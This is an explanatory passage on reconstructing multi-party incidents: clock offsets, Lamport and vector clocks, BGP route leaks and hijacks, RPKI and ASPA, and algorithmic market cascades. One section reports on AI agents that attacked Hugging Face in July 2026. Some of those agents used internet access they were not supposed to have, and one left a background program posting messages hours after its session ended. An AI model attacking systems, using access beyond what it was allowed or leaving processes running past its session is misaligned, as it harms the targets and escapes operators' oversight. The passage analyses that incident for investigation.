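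The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended that regulators require GPS-synchronized recorders at every type of facility whose data a future investigation might need. It considered the cost modest compared with the labor of matching thousands of data items by hand. NERC, the industry body that wrote the grid's reliability rules, had already told its regional councils in February 2004 to set criteria for synchronized recorders within a year. Its later standard PRC-002 requires event and fault recorders at selected sites to stay within two milliseconds of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international time standard.

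### Measuring one clock against another

The difference between two clocks at the same moment is called the *clock offset*, and *drift* is the rate at which it changes. If supplier S's clock gains 20 microseconds per second on firm A's, the offset grows by 72 milliseconds in an hour and by about 1.7 seconds in a day. Computers therefore need to correct their clocks regularly. The usual method is the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which estimates the offset from a message and its reply. A computer would normally ask a time server, but the calculation is the same if A asks S directly:

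| Event | A's clock | S's clock |
|---|---|---|
| A sends a request | 100.000 s | |
| S receives it | | 100.350 s |
| S sends its answer | | 100.360 s |
| A receives the answer | 100.110 s | |

A waited 0.110 seconds, of which S spent 0.010 preparing the answer. The messages were therefore traveling for

0.110 − 0.010 = 0.100 seconds.

The request seems to have taken 0.350 seconds, which is the offset plus the real travel time. The answer seems to have arrived 0.250 seconds before S sent it, which is the offset minus the travel time back. If both trips took equally long, averaging the two figures cancels the travel times:

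offset = (0.350 + 0.250) / 2 = 0.300 seconds.

S's clock is therefore about 0.300 seconds ahead of A's. A can't verify that the trips took equally long, but it can calculate the largest possible error. The offset is 0.250 seconds if the request took the entire 0.100 seconds and the answer arrived instantly, and 0.350 seconds if the reverse happened. The estimate is wrong by at most half the round-trip delay, or 0.050 seconds, apart from any drift during the exchange and the limited precision of the clocks.

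### Was the first order booked before the timeout?

Suppose the timeout in the double order came at 10:00:35.000 on A's clock. Checking S's order list before resending could have helped A's agent only if S had already booked the first order by then. To find out whether better instructions could have helped the agent avoid the mistake, an investigator therefore needs to know whether the booking in S's log happened before the timeout in A's log.

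Suppose S's log gives the booking time as 10:00:35.200. S's clock was between 0.250 and 0.350 seconds ahead of A's, so S booked the order between 10:00:34.850 and 10:00:34.950 on A's clock. That entire range is before the timeout. Without the correction, the booking would appear to be 0.2 seconds too late.

If the booking were stamped 10:00:35.320 in S's log, it would fall between 10:00:34.970 and 10:00:35.070 on A's clock. The timeout lies inside this range, so the investigator couldn't tell whether the booking or the timeout came first. Reporting that the booking came 20 milliseconds after the timeout would be a mistake, because that figure relies on the estimated offset of 0.300 seconds and ignores its uncertainty.

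Even the first result depends on when A measured the offset. If the measurement was an hour old and the clocks might have drifted apart or together by up to 20 microseconds per second, the range widens by 72 milliseconds on each side. The booking could then have happened any time from 10:00:34.778 to 10:00:35.022, so the order is no longer certain. A and S should keep a history of their clock measurements and corrections with their other logs. This history also helps explain why, within a single log, a later event can have an earlier time than the one before it, which can happen when a computer sets its clock back. If the log also numbers its entries, their order remains clear.

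Two companies rarely exchange time requests, but their ordinary messages can serve the same purpose. The second order and its confirmation, for example, are also a message and a reply. If A and S both recorded when they sent and received them, an investigator has the same four readings and can calculate the offset later.

More messages can narrow the range. A message can't arrive before it is sent, so every message from A to S sets an upper limit on how far S's clock was ahead, and every message from S to A sets a lower limit. Suppose one unusually fast message left A at 10:02:00.000 and reached S at 10:02:00.310, each by its own clock. S's clock was then at most 0.310 seconds ahead. In the uncertain case, the booking would have happened at 10:00:35.010 or later on A's clock, so it came after the timeout. This holds only if the offset barely changed in the minute and a half between the booking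 and the fast message.

### Ordering events without clocks

Leslie Lamport showed in 1978, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, that messages can put events in order even without usable clocks. He defined a relation called "happened before" with three rules:

1. If two events occur in the same process (one program carrying out steps in sequence), the earlier one happened before the later one.
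2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If one event happened before a second, and the second before a third, then the first happened before the third.

If the rules don't order two events, Lamport calls them *concurrent*, meaning that neither could have influenced the other through the messages and steps the rules cover. Concurrent events may have happened at different times.

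To record the relation, each process can keep a counter, raise it at every event and attach its value to every message. If a message arrives with a higher value, the recipient sets its counter to that value before raising it. An event that happened before another then always has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened before another. With *vector clocks*, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed independently in the late 1980s, the values do show whether one event happened before another, because each process keeps one counter for every process. When a process receives a message, it sets each counter to the larger of its own value and the message's, then raises the counter for itself.

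| Event in the double order | Lamport's counter | Vector clock (A, S) |
|---|---|---|
| A sends the first order | 1 | (1, 0) |
| S receives it | 2 | (1, 1) |
| A's software reports a timeout | 2 | (2, 0) |
| S books the first order | 3 | (1, 2) |
| A sends the second order | 3 | (3, 0) |
| S receives it | 4 | (3, 3) |
| S books the second order | 5 | (3, 4) |

One event happened before another if no number in its vector is higher than the matching number in the other's and at least one is lower. A therefore sent the first order, (1, 0), before S booked the second, (3, 4). The timeout, (2, 0), and the first booking, (1, 2), each have one higher number, so they are concurrent. Lamport's single counter gives them 2 and 3, which makes the timeout look earlier even though neither happened before the other.

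An investigator can't use either kind of counter to answer the question about the booking and the timeout, because no message connects them, and so needs clocks. Counters can also hide a cause in this case, because the timeout resulted from a message that did not arrive. S's slowness caused A's agent to send the order again, yet nothing S did appears before the timeout in the relation. An investigator who looked for causes only among the events that come before the timeout in the relation would overlook S.

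Counters, like parent pointers in a trace, do not capture influence through shared data. They would show that T's midnight job came before A's stock query only if the job had stored its counter with the figure and T's software had read both.

The main limitation of counters is that A and S must build them into their software, include them in every message and save them in their logs before anything goes wrong. A vector clock also needs an entry for every participant, which is awkward when companies start a new agent instance for each message. If one company drops the counters, it breaks the connection, much as it can break a trace. Trace context already provides part of the order, because a span at S that points to A's call shows that A's call began first.

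If nobody kept counters, investigators can still apply Lamport's rules to ordinary logs, provided they can recognize the same message at both ends, for example by its A2A message ID. They can then determine that A sent the second order before S received it, however wrong the clocks are.

### Estimating times inside a transcript

The transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, that it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The researchers therefore built their own method for doing so during their second visit and revised it substantially during the third.

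The researchers looked for places in the transcripts where an agent had learned the real time from its surroundings. Some agents had run the `date` command. Others had received the current time with a website's response, often because they had internet access they weren't supposed to have. A program collected these readings and checked that each came from the tool call in question, since a date in a transcript may be part of a document the agent was reading. It rejected readings that contradicted the transcript's order or its start and end times. In the early parts of some transcripts, the researchers also used the time of the agent's first post on the message board.

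The method assumes that every transcript entry between two known times took equally long. If entry 200 shows 14:00 and entry 240 shows 14:10, it dates entry 230 to 14:07:30. But if entry 201 was a command that ran for nine minutes, entry 230 occurred at about 14:09:45. Before the first known time and after the last, the method extends the trend only if at least four nearby readings fit a straight line well. Otherwise it uses the transcript's approximate start or end time. OpenAI removed the details of how the method handles resets of an agent's workspace.

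To test the method, the researchers hid one known time at a time and estimated it from its neighbors, in about 139,000 cases. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures understate the error across whole transcripts, because known times tend to cluster and the test could only use those with others nearby. Even in this test, the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Wijk and colleagues expect that other estimates may also be off by hours near the ends of a transcript or where known times are sparse.

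OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls. The method had used ten of these calls as known times, and those times were right to within a few seconds. The other ten calls fell between known times, and their estimates were right to within a few minutes. This is the better test because it compares the estimates with OpenAI's separate records, but ten estimates is a small sample. If a quarter of all such estimates were off by more than a few minutes, a sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The sample also had no estimates from before the first known time or after the last.

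This accuracy was enough for the researchers' hourly charts and for ordering the main steps of the attack, which were hours apart. It wouldn't be enough to match an agent's command to one of many similar requests that reached a server in the same minute.

The message board recorded better times for anything an agent posted there. On July 13, for example, one agent posted its key for signing messages at 07:54:18.501, and another posted its own at 07:54:19.718. The board's entries show which came first, but estimates from the two transcripts probably couldn't.

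The board also helped put events in order in the way Lamport described. An agent can't read a message before another agent has written it, so an agent that followed posted instructions must have acted after they were posted. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

Lamport's first rule was less dependable here, because a transcript didn't always contain the full sequence of an agent's actions. A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state and deleted the recent part of its transcript, but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. Another message appeared about three and a half hours after the corresponding transcript ended, because the agent had started a background program that posted a message whenever someone ran a certain tool. The agent's command therefore took effect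 hours after the agent issued it.

### How accurate the clocks need to be

Financial markets have some of the strictest clock rules. In the EU, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 25 set different limits according to the speed of trading:

| Activity | Largest permitted difference from UTC |
|---|---|
| Trading venue that processes an order in 1 millisecond or less | 100 microseconds |
| Slower electronic trading venue | 1 millisecond |
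| Trading firm using high-frequency algorithms | 100 microseconds |
| Trading by voice | 1 second |

In 2025 the EU adopted a replacement, Delegated Regulation 2025/1155. The duty to synchronize clocks now also covers firms that publish trade data, including the providers of the EU's planned combined price feeds.

Even the strictest limit on clock error leaves the order of some events uncertain. If two venues' clocks can each be wrong by up to 100 microseconds, they can differ from each other by up to 200 microseconds. The order of two events recorded by different clocks is certain only if their timestamps differ by more than the sum of the clocks' maximum errors.

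By the same rule, most agent incidents don't require clocks as precise as a trading venue's. The midnight stock count and the delivery at eight were eight hours apart, so A could order them even if a clock was wrong by an hour. The first booking came about 0.1 seconds before the timeout, so each clock had to be accurate to within 0.05 seconds. Accuracy to within a few tens of milliseconds would probably be enough to settle most disputes between companies, because a language model often takes a second or more to plan a step. Well-maintained NTP can usually achieve this on ordinary servers. Exceptions include agents that trade on financial markets and software that reacts within milliseconds without a model in the loop.

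RTS 25 also required venues and trading firms to be able to identify the exact point in their systems where they applied a timestamp, and to show that this point stayed the same. This requirement would be at least as useful for agents. For A's order, the time in a log could be when the model proposed the call, when A's software sent it, when S's server received it, when S's agent accepted it or when S's database stored it. In the double order, the first and last of these were about thirty seconds apart. If S's log lists only an "order time", an investigator faces the same problem as investigators did with the generators in 2003, however accurate S's clock is.

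## How network operators reconstruct misrouted internet traffic

The investigators of the 2003 blackout had to collect records from many companies and correct the timestamps. Engineers investigating misrouted internet traffic can start with public records, because many networks send copies of their routing messages to shared archives. These archives are often enough to identify the network that made the mistake, but they contain almost nothing about why it happened.

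### How networks announce their addresses

The internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks called *autonomous systems*, each with its own number. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbors which addresses they can reach. Suppose network 1 announces a block of addresses to network 2. Network 2 can repeat the announcement to network 3, adding its own number in front, and network 3 can do the same. The next network then receives the path "3 2 1". Traffic to the addresses will follow this path from left to right, the reverse of the direction the announcement traveled.

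If a router knows several routes to an address, it uses the most specific one, which is the route to the smallest block containing that address. The number after the slash in a block such as 208.65.152.0/22 is how many leading bits all its addresses share, so a larger number means a smaller block. A /22 contains 1,024 addresses, a /24 contains 256 and a /25 contains 128. If two routes lead to the same block, the router follows the preferences set by the router's owner and otherwise tends to choose the shorter path. BGP itself doesn't check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces.

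In a *hijack*, a network announces someone else's addresses without permission, usually as if they were its own. *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (RFC 7908; Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines a *route leak* as "the propagation of routing announcement(s) beyond their intended scope". The intended scope depends on who pays whom. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet, while *peers* exchange their own and their customers' traffic, typically without payment. If a customer with two providers passes one provider's routes to the other, it offers to carry traffic between them, which it isn't paid to do and may not have the capacity for. Sriram and colleagues call this a hairpin turn. They note that leaks can be malicious but most often result from accidental misconfiguration.

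### The public collectors

The two main archives are RouteViews, which the University of Oregon runs, and the Routing Information Service (RIS) of RIPE NCC, the organization that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East. Volunteer networks connect to a collector as they would to any neighboring network. The collector stores every announcement and withdrawal it receives, with the time, the sender and the path, but carries no traffic. In 2008, RIS had roughly 600 such connections at 16 exchange points, according to RIPE NCC (2008).

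### YouTube, February 24, 2008

RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* uses this archive to reconstruct how YouTube became unreachable for much of the internet. All three youtube.com addresses were in the block 208.65.153.0/24. YouTube normally announced only the larger /22 block that contained it.

| Time (UTC) | Event in the archive | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces the /24, and its provider PCCW Global passes the announcement on | Routers prefer the /24 to YouTube's /22 and send YouTube's traffic to Pakistan |
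| 18:49 | The false route reaches its greatest extent among the networks that feed RIS | |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | The two routes compete, and YouTube gets some of its traffic back |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two /25s that make up the /24 | Every router that receives them sends the traffic to YouTube |
| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom's number appears twice in the false paths | The false route looks longer, so more routers switch to YouTube's /24 |
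| 21:01 | PCCW withdraws the routes that Pakistan Telecom originated | The hijack ends |

The evidence for who did what is in the paths. RIPE NCC's own network, number 3333, received the false route in two forms:

```
3333 6320 3549 3491 17557
3333 12859 3491 17557
```

The rightmost number in each path is the origin, so the announcement started at 17557, Pakistan Telecom. Both paths then go through 3491, PCCW. Other networks repeated the error, but PCCW was the first, and as Pakistan Telecom's provider it was best placed to check which addresses its customer should be announcing.

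From 20:52, RIPE NCC's network instead used the path `3333 3356 3549 36561`, which ends at YouTube. It probably switched then because the extra 17557 had lengthened the shorter false path from four numbers to five, while the correct path had only four. Network 3549 appears in both a false path and the correct one, so it had evidently switched routes too.

Investigators could tell from the archive, without PCCW's internal logs, that PCCW did not end the hijack by cutting off its customer, Pakistan Telecom. PCCW was still passing on routes that other Pakistani networks sent through Pakistan Telecom.

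When RIPE NCC checked the archive after the event, 112 of the networks feeding it had YouTube's /22, 105 had the /24, and only 21 had the /25. The /25 was YouTube's last countermeasure and would have worked wherever it arrived, but most of these networks didn't receive it. RIPE NCC warns that the data can't show how many sites had their traffic to YouTube diverted.

Operators who looked at the event from their own networks saw different things. In the mailing list exchange *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack* (McPherson, 2008), one operator says that only YouTube's peers, and none of its providers, seemed to have accepted the /24 route it announced at 20:07. McPherson replies that this simply resulted from routers choosing the shortest path and from providers' own preferences. A network passes on only the route it has chosen, so it may have received a route that an operator elsewhere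 doesn't see.

According to RIPE NCC, Pakistan aimed to block YouTube. The routing announcements are consistent with this, but they would have looked the same if Pakistan Telecom had wanted to spy on YouTube's visitors.

### Venezuela, January 2, 2026

The question of intent became more important on January 3, 2026, when US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. A US general said that Cyber Command had helped prepare the way. Helton therefore searched public routing data for traces of a cyber operation and reported in the security newsletter *Radar #16* (2026) a leak from 15:40 UTC on January 2, about 14 hours before the attack.

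The leak involved eight blocks of addresses belonging to Dayco Telecom, a hosting company in Caracas. Banks and internet providers were among those using them. One of the archived messages, shortened, contains this:

```
time:    1767368421 (15:40:21 UTC)
sender:  24482
block:   200.74.226.0/24
path:    24482 52320 8048 (nine times) 6762 1299 269832 21980
```

The route started at Dayco (21980) and reached the Italian company Sparkle (6762) through two other networks. CANTV (8048), Venezuela's state-owned telecom company, learned the route from Sparkle and passed it to GlobeNet (52320), a Colombian company. Sparkle and GlobeNet are both providers of CANTV, so this is a hairpin turn, and nobody disputes that it was a leak. Helton pointed out that whoever controls a point on such a route could collect valuable intelligence. He acknowledged that anomalies are frequent and left the purpose open.

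#### Testing the explanation

Cloudflare's monitoring service, Radar, had reported the leak, and Cloudflare examined it in *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela* (Herdes). Herdes proposes that CANTV's filter for outgoing routes was too loose. Such a filter can check where CANTV learned a route, or only whether the addresses belong to one of its customers. If CANTV lost its direct route to Dayco, a customer, and learned another from Sparkle, a filter that checked only the addresses would let the second route through to GlobeNet without anyone doing anything.

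The two explanations fit the evidence to different degrees:

| Evidence | If the filter was too loose | If someone wanted to intercept traffic |
|---|---|---|
| CANTV had caused eleven leaks since the start of December | Expected until someone fixed the filter | Most of them would need another explanation |
| CANTV's number appears nine times in a row | A common way to keep traffic off a connection | Self-defeating, because it makes the route less attractive |
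| CANTV passed its own customer's addresses from one provider to another | Explains why the filter let them through | Mostly unnecessary, because CANTV already carried traffic for Dayco |
| The leaks came in several bursts between 15:30 and 17:45 | Fits an unstable connection | Possible |
| They began more than twelve hours before the attack | A coincidence | Possible |

The earlier leaks are probably the strongest evidence against a connection, because they show that the fault could occur without a military operation. Herdes also cites the timing, which is less convincing because anyone gathering intelligence for an attack would do so beforehand.

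Dayco's status as CANTV's customer is inferred from public data. Of 1,813 networks that feed the collectors, 9.9% had a path with CANTV and Dayco next to each other, and nearly all of those paths implied that CANTV was the provider.

Madory, in *Ephemeral Leaks and Automated BGP Route Leak Detection*, followed one of Dayco's blocks through the RouteViews archive second by second. GlobeNet reported these changes, among others:

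| Time (UTC) | GlobeNet's route to Dayco |
|---|---|
| 15:35:39.90 | Through CANTV and network 23520, another of CANTV's providers |
| 15:36:51.72 | None |
| 15:40:19.44 | Without CANTV |
| 15:40:19.71 | Through CANTV and Sparkle (the reported leak) |
| 15:40:49.57 | Through CANTV and 23520 |

The reported leak therefore lasted about 30 seconds from GlobeNet's point of view. Just before and after it, CANTV was leaking the same addresses by another route. In between, the addresses had briefly become unreachable. When that happens, routers try one backup route after another until they settle on one or give up, and some of these routes break the rules. In another case from March 2026, Madory found a leaked route used for less than a second. He argues that many, and perhaps most, of the leaks on Radar are short-lived effects of this kind, because Radar reports a leak whenever a single message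 contains a faulty path.

Leaks were so frequent that a search around any important date is likely to find one. Eleven in about five weeks is roughly one every three days. If they occurred at random, the chance of at least one in the 24 hours before the attack would be about a quarter. Leaks tend to come in bursts, so the true chance may be lower, but the coincidence is still unremarkable.

The routing data from the day of the attack don't suggest a large operation against Venezuela's routes either. Peirano, Faria and Acosta (2026), in *How Did the Internet Respond in Venezuela on 3 January?*, found that the number of Venezuelan IPv4 blocks visible worldwide fell by about 1.5% at its lowest point. This figure has little bearing on whether traffic was intercepted, because interception could leave every block visible.

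#### Why the data can't show intent

A routing announcement doesn't record why it was sent. A careless engineer and an intruder controlling CANTV's router could have produced the same messages, and an intruder who knew about the earlier leaks might have imitated them. Based on the public data, an accident is much more likely than a deliberate operation, but Herdes is right that the data can't settle the matter. An investigator would need CANTV's router settings, their change history and a list of who had logged in.

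Cloudflare had that kind of information when it caused a leak of its own three weeks later. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, by Herdes and Strickx, explains that an error in an automated configuration caused a router in Miami to leak routes for 25 minutes. Outsiders could have identified Cloudflare from the paths, but only Cloudflare could confirm the cause.

### Forged paths and missing traffic

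A path is reliable evidence only if the networks on it are honest. Each network should add its own number to the path, but BGP doesn't stop it from adding others or removing some. *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs* (Herdes, Walters and Zhang, June 2026) describes recent hijacks in which the attacker apparently relied on unused network numbers and invented paths, which helped hide who was responsible.

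A forger can write anything into the announcement it sends, but the honest networks that repeat the announcement add their real numbers to the left of the path. An investigator can compare paths from many collectors and look for the point where they all meet. If Pakistan Telecom had used a false number in the YouTube case, this comparison would still have led to PCCW, which could have checked which customer had sent the route.

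Collectors may also miss a hijack that affects only a few networks. Even a complete record of announcements would show only where routers were set to send traffic, not the traffic itself, so investigators couldn't tell from it whether anybody read Dayco's data or whether the 30-second leak diverted any traffic.

### What RPKI and ASPA add

In 2008, RIPE NCC's members were still discussing digital certificates for internet addresses. Those discussions led to the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in which the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record (a ROA) naming the network that may originate it. Other networks can then reject announcements with a different origin, a check called *origin validation*. If YouTube had published a ROA and PCCW had checked it, PCCW could have rejected Pakistan Telecom's /24.

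Origin validation would not have stopped the Venezuelan leak, although Helton had noted that Sparkle lacked some of these protections. Dayco was the correct origin, so the leaked route would have passed the check. An attacker can also get past the check by putting the rightful network's number at the end of a false path. Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* describes how a 2026 hijack of addresses belonging to the hosting company Hetzner passed origin validation.

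A newer kind of record, ASPA (Autonomous System Provider Authorization), is used to check a route's path. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers. Zhang and Herdes explain in *ASPA* that a normal route climbs from customer to provider, may cross between two peers at the top, and then descends from provider to customer. A route that descends and then climbs again is a leak.

When GlobeNet receives a route from its customer CANTV, each network earlier in the path should have passed the route to one of its own providers. In the leaked path, Sparkle passed the route to CANTV, so GlobeNet's router would check whether Sparkle had listed CANTV as a provider. Sparkle is one of the large networks that have no providers, and it could declare this with a special entry. GlobeNet would then reject the route without CANTV having to do anything.

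These lists could replace some of the guesswork investigators do about which networks are customers of which. Herdes had to infer that CANTV was Dayco's provider, but a signed list from Dayco would have been direct evidence. However, ASPA doesn't prove that a route followed its stated path. Zhang and Herdes note that a provider could still invent a connection to another network and offer its customers a false path that passes the check.

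Adoption of the two records differs greatly.

| | Origin records (ROAs) | Provider lists (ASPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 50% of routed address blocks in August 2025; 67% of routes in a 2026 estimate | About 0.5% of networks in early 2026 |
| Recent growth | 10% more addresses covered in 2025 | From 87 to 556 networks in 2025 |
| Status of the check | In use | Still a draft standard in August 2026 |

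The 50% figure comes from Testart and Wolff's *The Role of RIRs in RPKI Adoption* (2025), and the 67% figure from a company blog post, Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past*. The two figures may not count exactly the same thing. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports the growth in ROAs and the share of networks with provider lists, and a version on a RIPE NCC mailing list gives the number of networks. A published record helps only where other networks check it. Indonesia does both, with records covering more than 90% of its routes and an internet exchange that drops invalid ones, according to MANRS's *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia*.

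ASPA should spread faster now that networks can publish their lists more easily. All five regional address registries have committed to supporting it by the end of 2026, according to ARIN's *NRO RPKI Program* (2025), and the Asia-Pacific registry, APNIC (2026), had begun supporting it by July. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure for checking paths, but that procedure isn't final, and router software has to support it before the lists can block a leak.

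### What could work for agents

A network has to announce its addresses publicly, because other networks need them to send it traffic. These announcements reveal some business relationships but little else. When firm A's purchasing agent sends supplier S an order, only S needs to see it. The order may contain prices or other confidential information, so neither company would want a copy in an open archive.

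An archive of agents' messages would also need far more participants than the collectors do. Networks repeat one another's announcements, so the collectors hold evidence about many networks that never volunteered, but nobody repeats A's order to S. If one company in ten sent copies of its messages to an archive, independently of the others, the archive would have copies from both companies for only 1% of exchanges and from at least one company for 19%.

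Companies that do business with each other could still use a neutral collector, as network operators do, to record details of their messages without the text. A and S could each report the two companies' names, the trace-id and a digest of the message. The digest should include a random number that both companies keep private, since an outsider could otherwise guess the text of a short order and check the guess against the digest. For the double order, if A used one trace for the purchase, the collector would have reports from both companies of two messages with the same trace-id, about thirty seconds apart. It would also record when each report arrived, which would reduce the need to align the companies' clocks.

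If A and S later disagreed about the quantity, either could produce the text and show that it matched the digest. The collector would need to restrict access, because even these details reveal how often A buys from S. Like the routing archives, the collector's records would show that A's agent sent a second order but not why.

Identifiers can disappear from trace context as they do from BGP, and companies could also copy a method for finding where this happens. A 2022 extension to BGP lets networks label a route that should go only to customers, so that later networks can recognize a leak. Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang, in *BGP Role model*, announced test addresses with this label from all of Cloudflare's locations and looked for them in the public archives. The label was missing from 33.1% of the IPv4 paths they found, and two large networks, Arelion and GTT, appeared in 96.6% of the paths without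 it. Both confirmed that they had been removing it as a precaution after faulty labels had caused outages. Arelion stopped soon afterward, but GTT was still removing it when the results came out in August 2026.

A could send harmless test requests with known trace-ids through its router and tool providers in the same way. A would need the companies at the other end to report which trace-ids had arrived, because no public archive would contain them.

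## When interacting algorithms fail without a faulty part

In each of the routing incidents, at least one network had announced something it shouldn't have, and the path showed roughly where. Interaction failures, such as the double order, have no such faulty part.

### A book for $23.7 million

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices of the new copies climb and worked out that their sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using programs that set each price according to the other's (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

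Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

an increase of about 27%. At that rate, a price of $100 reaches $23.7 million after about 52 rounds, or seven and a half weeks at one round a day.

Each seller's rule is harmless if the other seller's price stays fixed. Against a fixed price of $100, profnath would charge $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06, and neither would change its price again. The end of the episode confirmed this for bordeebook. Its price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day, profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97, an ordinary markup of 27%.

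Prices spiral upward only if the product of the two multipliers is greater than one. If both sellers had undercut each other by profnath's margin, the product would have been 0.9966, and prices would have halved about every 204 rounds. Someone who inspected only one seller's program would have found one multiplier and no sign of trouble. Eisen notes that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A maximum price in either one would have stopped the spiral. Omitting it was careless, but did no damage until the two programs began setting prices based on each other's.

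Eisen reconstructed all this from two public prices. When he divided one by the other, he kept getting the same two ratios. His figures can be used to check the two rules. Applying them in turn to the first price of $1,730,045.91 gives $3,536,674 after five steps, which is within $2 of the $3,536,675.57 he saw at the end of the next day. Eight more rounds lead to the peak.

The prices don't explain why bordeebook wanted to be the more expensive seller. Eisen guessed that it had no copy and would have had to buy profnath's if a customer ordered one. He also expected such a spiral to be harder to decipher with more than two sellers. He could decipher this one because it involved only two sellers, their prices were public, and each followed a fixed rule that responded to a single number.

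### August 2007: strategies nobody could see

In the week of August 6, 2007, several hedge funds that used mathematical models to choose shares had unprecedented losses. Most of the hardest-hit funds were "market-neutral", meaning that they bought some shares and sold short (borrowed and sold) an equal value of others, so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far at some of the most successful of these funds.

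The funds kept their holdings secret, so outsiders could not do what Eisen had done. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type instead. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and sells short the winners, in proportion to how far each share's return differed from the average:

ωᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N

Here ωᵢ is the position in share i, Rᵢ is that share's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return, and N is the number of shares. The strategy earns money if prices move back toward where they were. Suppose it invests equal amounts in yesterday's loser and yesterday's winner, and the loser falls another 2% while the winner rises another 2%. The strategy loses 2% on each position, for a total loss of 4% of the amount invested in one of them.

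Khandani and Lo ran it on US shares and also calculated the results with borrowing that multiplied gains and losses by four.

| 2007 | Basic strategy | With more borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The S&P 500 share index rose on August 7 and 8, so investors were not simply getting out of shares. The rebound on August 10 also suggests that prices had moved because someone needed to sell, not because the companies' prospects had changed. Khandani and Lo infer that one or more large funds had closed their positions in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on loans and mortgages. This moved prices against other funds with similar positions, which then cut those positions to limit their losses and moved prices further.

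This feedback makes it hard to separate the first cause from the later ones. Each fund sold in response to earlier losses and caused further ones, and prices reflected only the combined effect. Reducing risk after a large loss is normally sensible. Khandani and Lo call it "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous" because so many funds did it at once.

The simulation shows that a fund using such a strategy would have lost money on the days when the real losses occurred. It doesn't show that any real fund held these positions, and Khandani and Lo describe their hypotheses as tentative. They also assumed the amount of borrowing, based on what the strategy would have needed in 2006 to match its average return in 1998.

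In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, a follow-up with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used about 805 million trades to calculate returns every five minutes. With this better data, they now dated the start of the selling to July and identified two bursts, from 10:45 to 11:30 on August 1 and from the opening of trading to 13:00 on August 6. They also found signs that firms which normally stand ready to buy and sell had pulled back starting on August 8. They still could not name the fund that sold first.

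In 2007, Khandani and Lo wrote that some industry professionals already knew what had happened. They also withdrew that claim in the follow-up a year later, because they now thought even those directly involved might not have been fully aware of the conditions around them. If so, one fund's complete records would have explained its own trades but not the losses across the industry.

### October 15, 2014: full records and no single cause

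Seven years later, investigators had the kind of data that Khandani and Lo lacked. On the morning of October 15, 2014, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury note fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes and returned to 1.99% in the next five. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so the price jumped and then dropped. No news explained either movement.

The *Joint Staff Report* (2015) from the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC examined orders and trades on the main electronic markets for Treasury securities and Treasury futures, which are contracts to buy or sell those securities later. The records identified the participants and were timed to the millisecond or better. The staff compared them with records from 16 other days and found no single cause.

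They could rule out several simple explanations. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, but a surprise of that size would normally have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points, and the jump came an hour later. There was no exceptionally large trade of the kind a typing error might produce. No type of firm changed its overall position much during the jump.

The staff were left with several conditions that may have mattered together. The volume of waiting offers to buy and sell had shrunk to about a fifth of its usual level. High-speed trading firms had reduced the size of their offers, while banks had widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and at times stopped offering to sell. A few firms that traded little that day canceled so many orders that the futures exchange slowed down. Firms also traded with themselves unusually often, probably because they ran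 several programs at once. As prices rose, such trades made up 14.9% of trading in the ten-year note on the cash market, where the securities themselves change hands, against 5.6% on the comparison days. The staff could not tell whether the cancellations or the self-trades had contributed.

How much any one order mattered depended on the exact state of the market when it arrived. Near the start of the jump, traders bought 3,000 futures contracts ($300 million in face value) in one order and 2,100 ($210 million) in another. Orders of this size were common on the comparison days and usually didn't move prices much. On October 15, the two coincided with a further drop in waiting offers, which new offers did not fully replace. To work out what would have happened without these two orders, an investigator would have to reconstruct every waiting offer and predict how every program would have responded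 to a slightly different market.

The reversal may have depended on orders placed earlier. Participants in the futures market could see only the ten best price levels on each side. Several large orders to sell thirty-year futures had been waiting above those levels, and at about 9:39 the rising price brought them into view. Prices then began to fall. If trading programs were reacting to these orders, the relevant log entries are from when the orders were placed, before the reversal.

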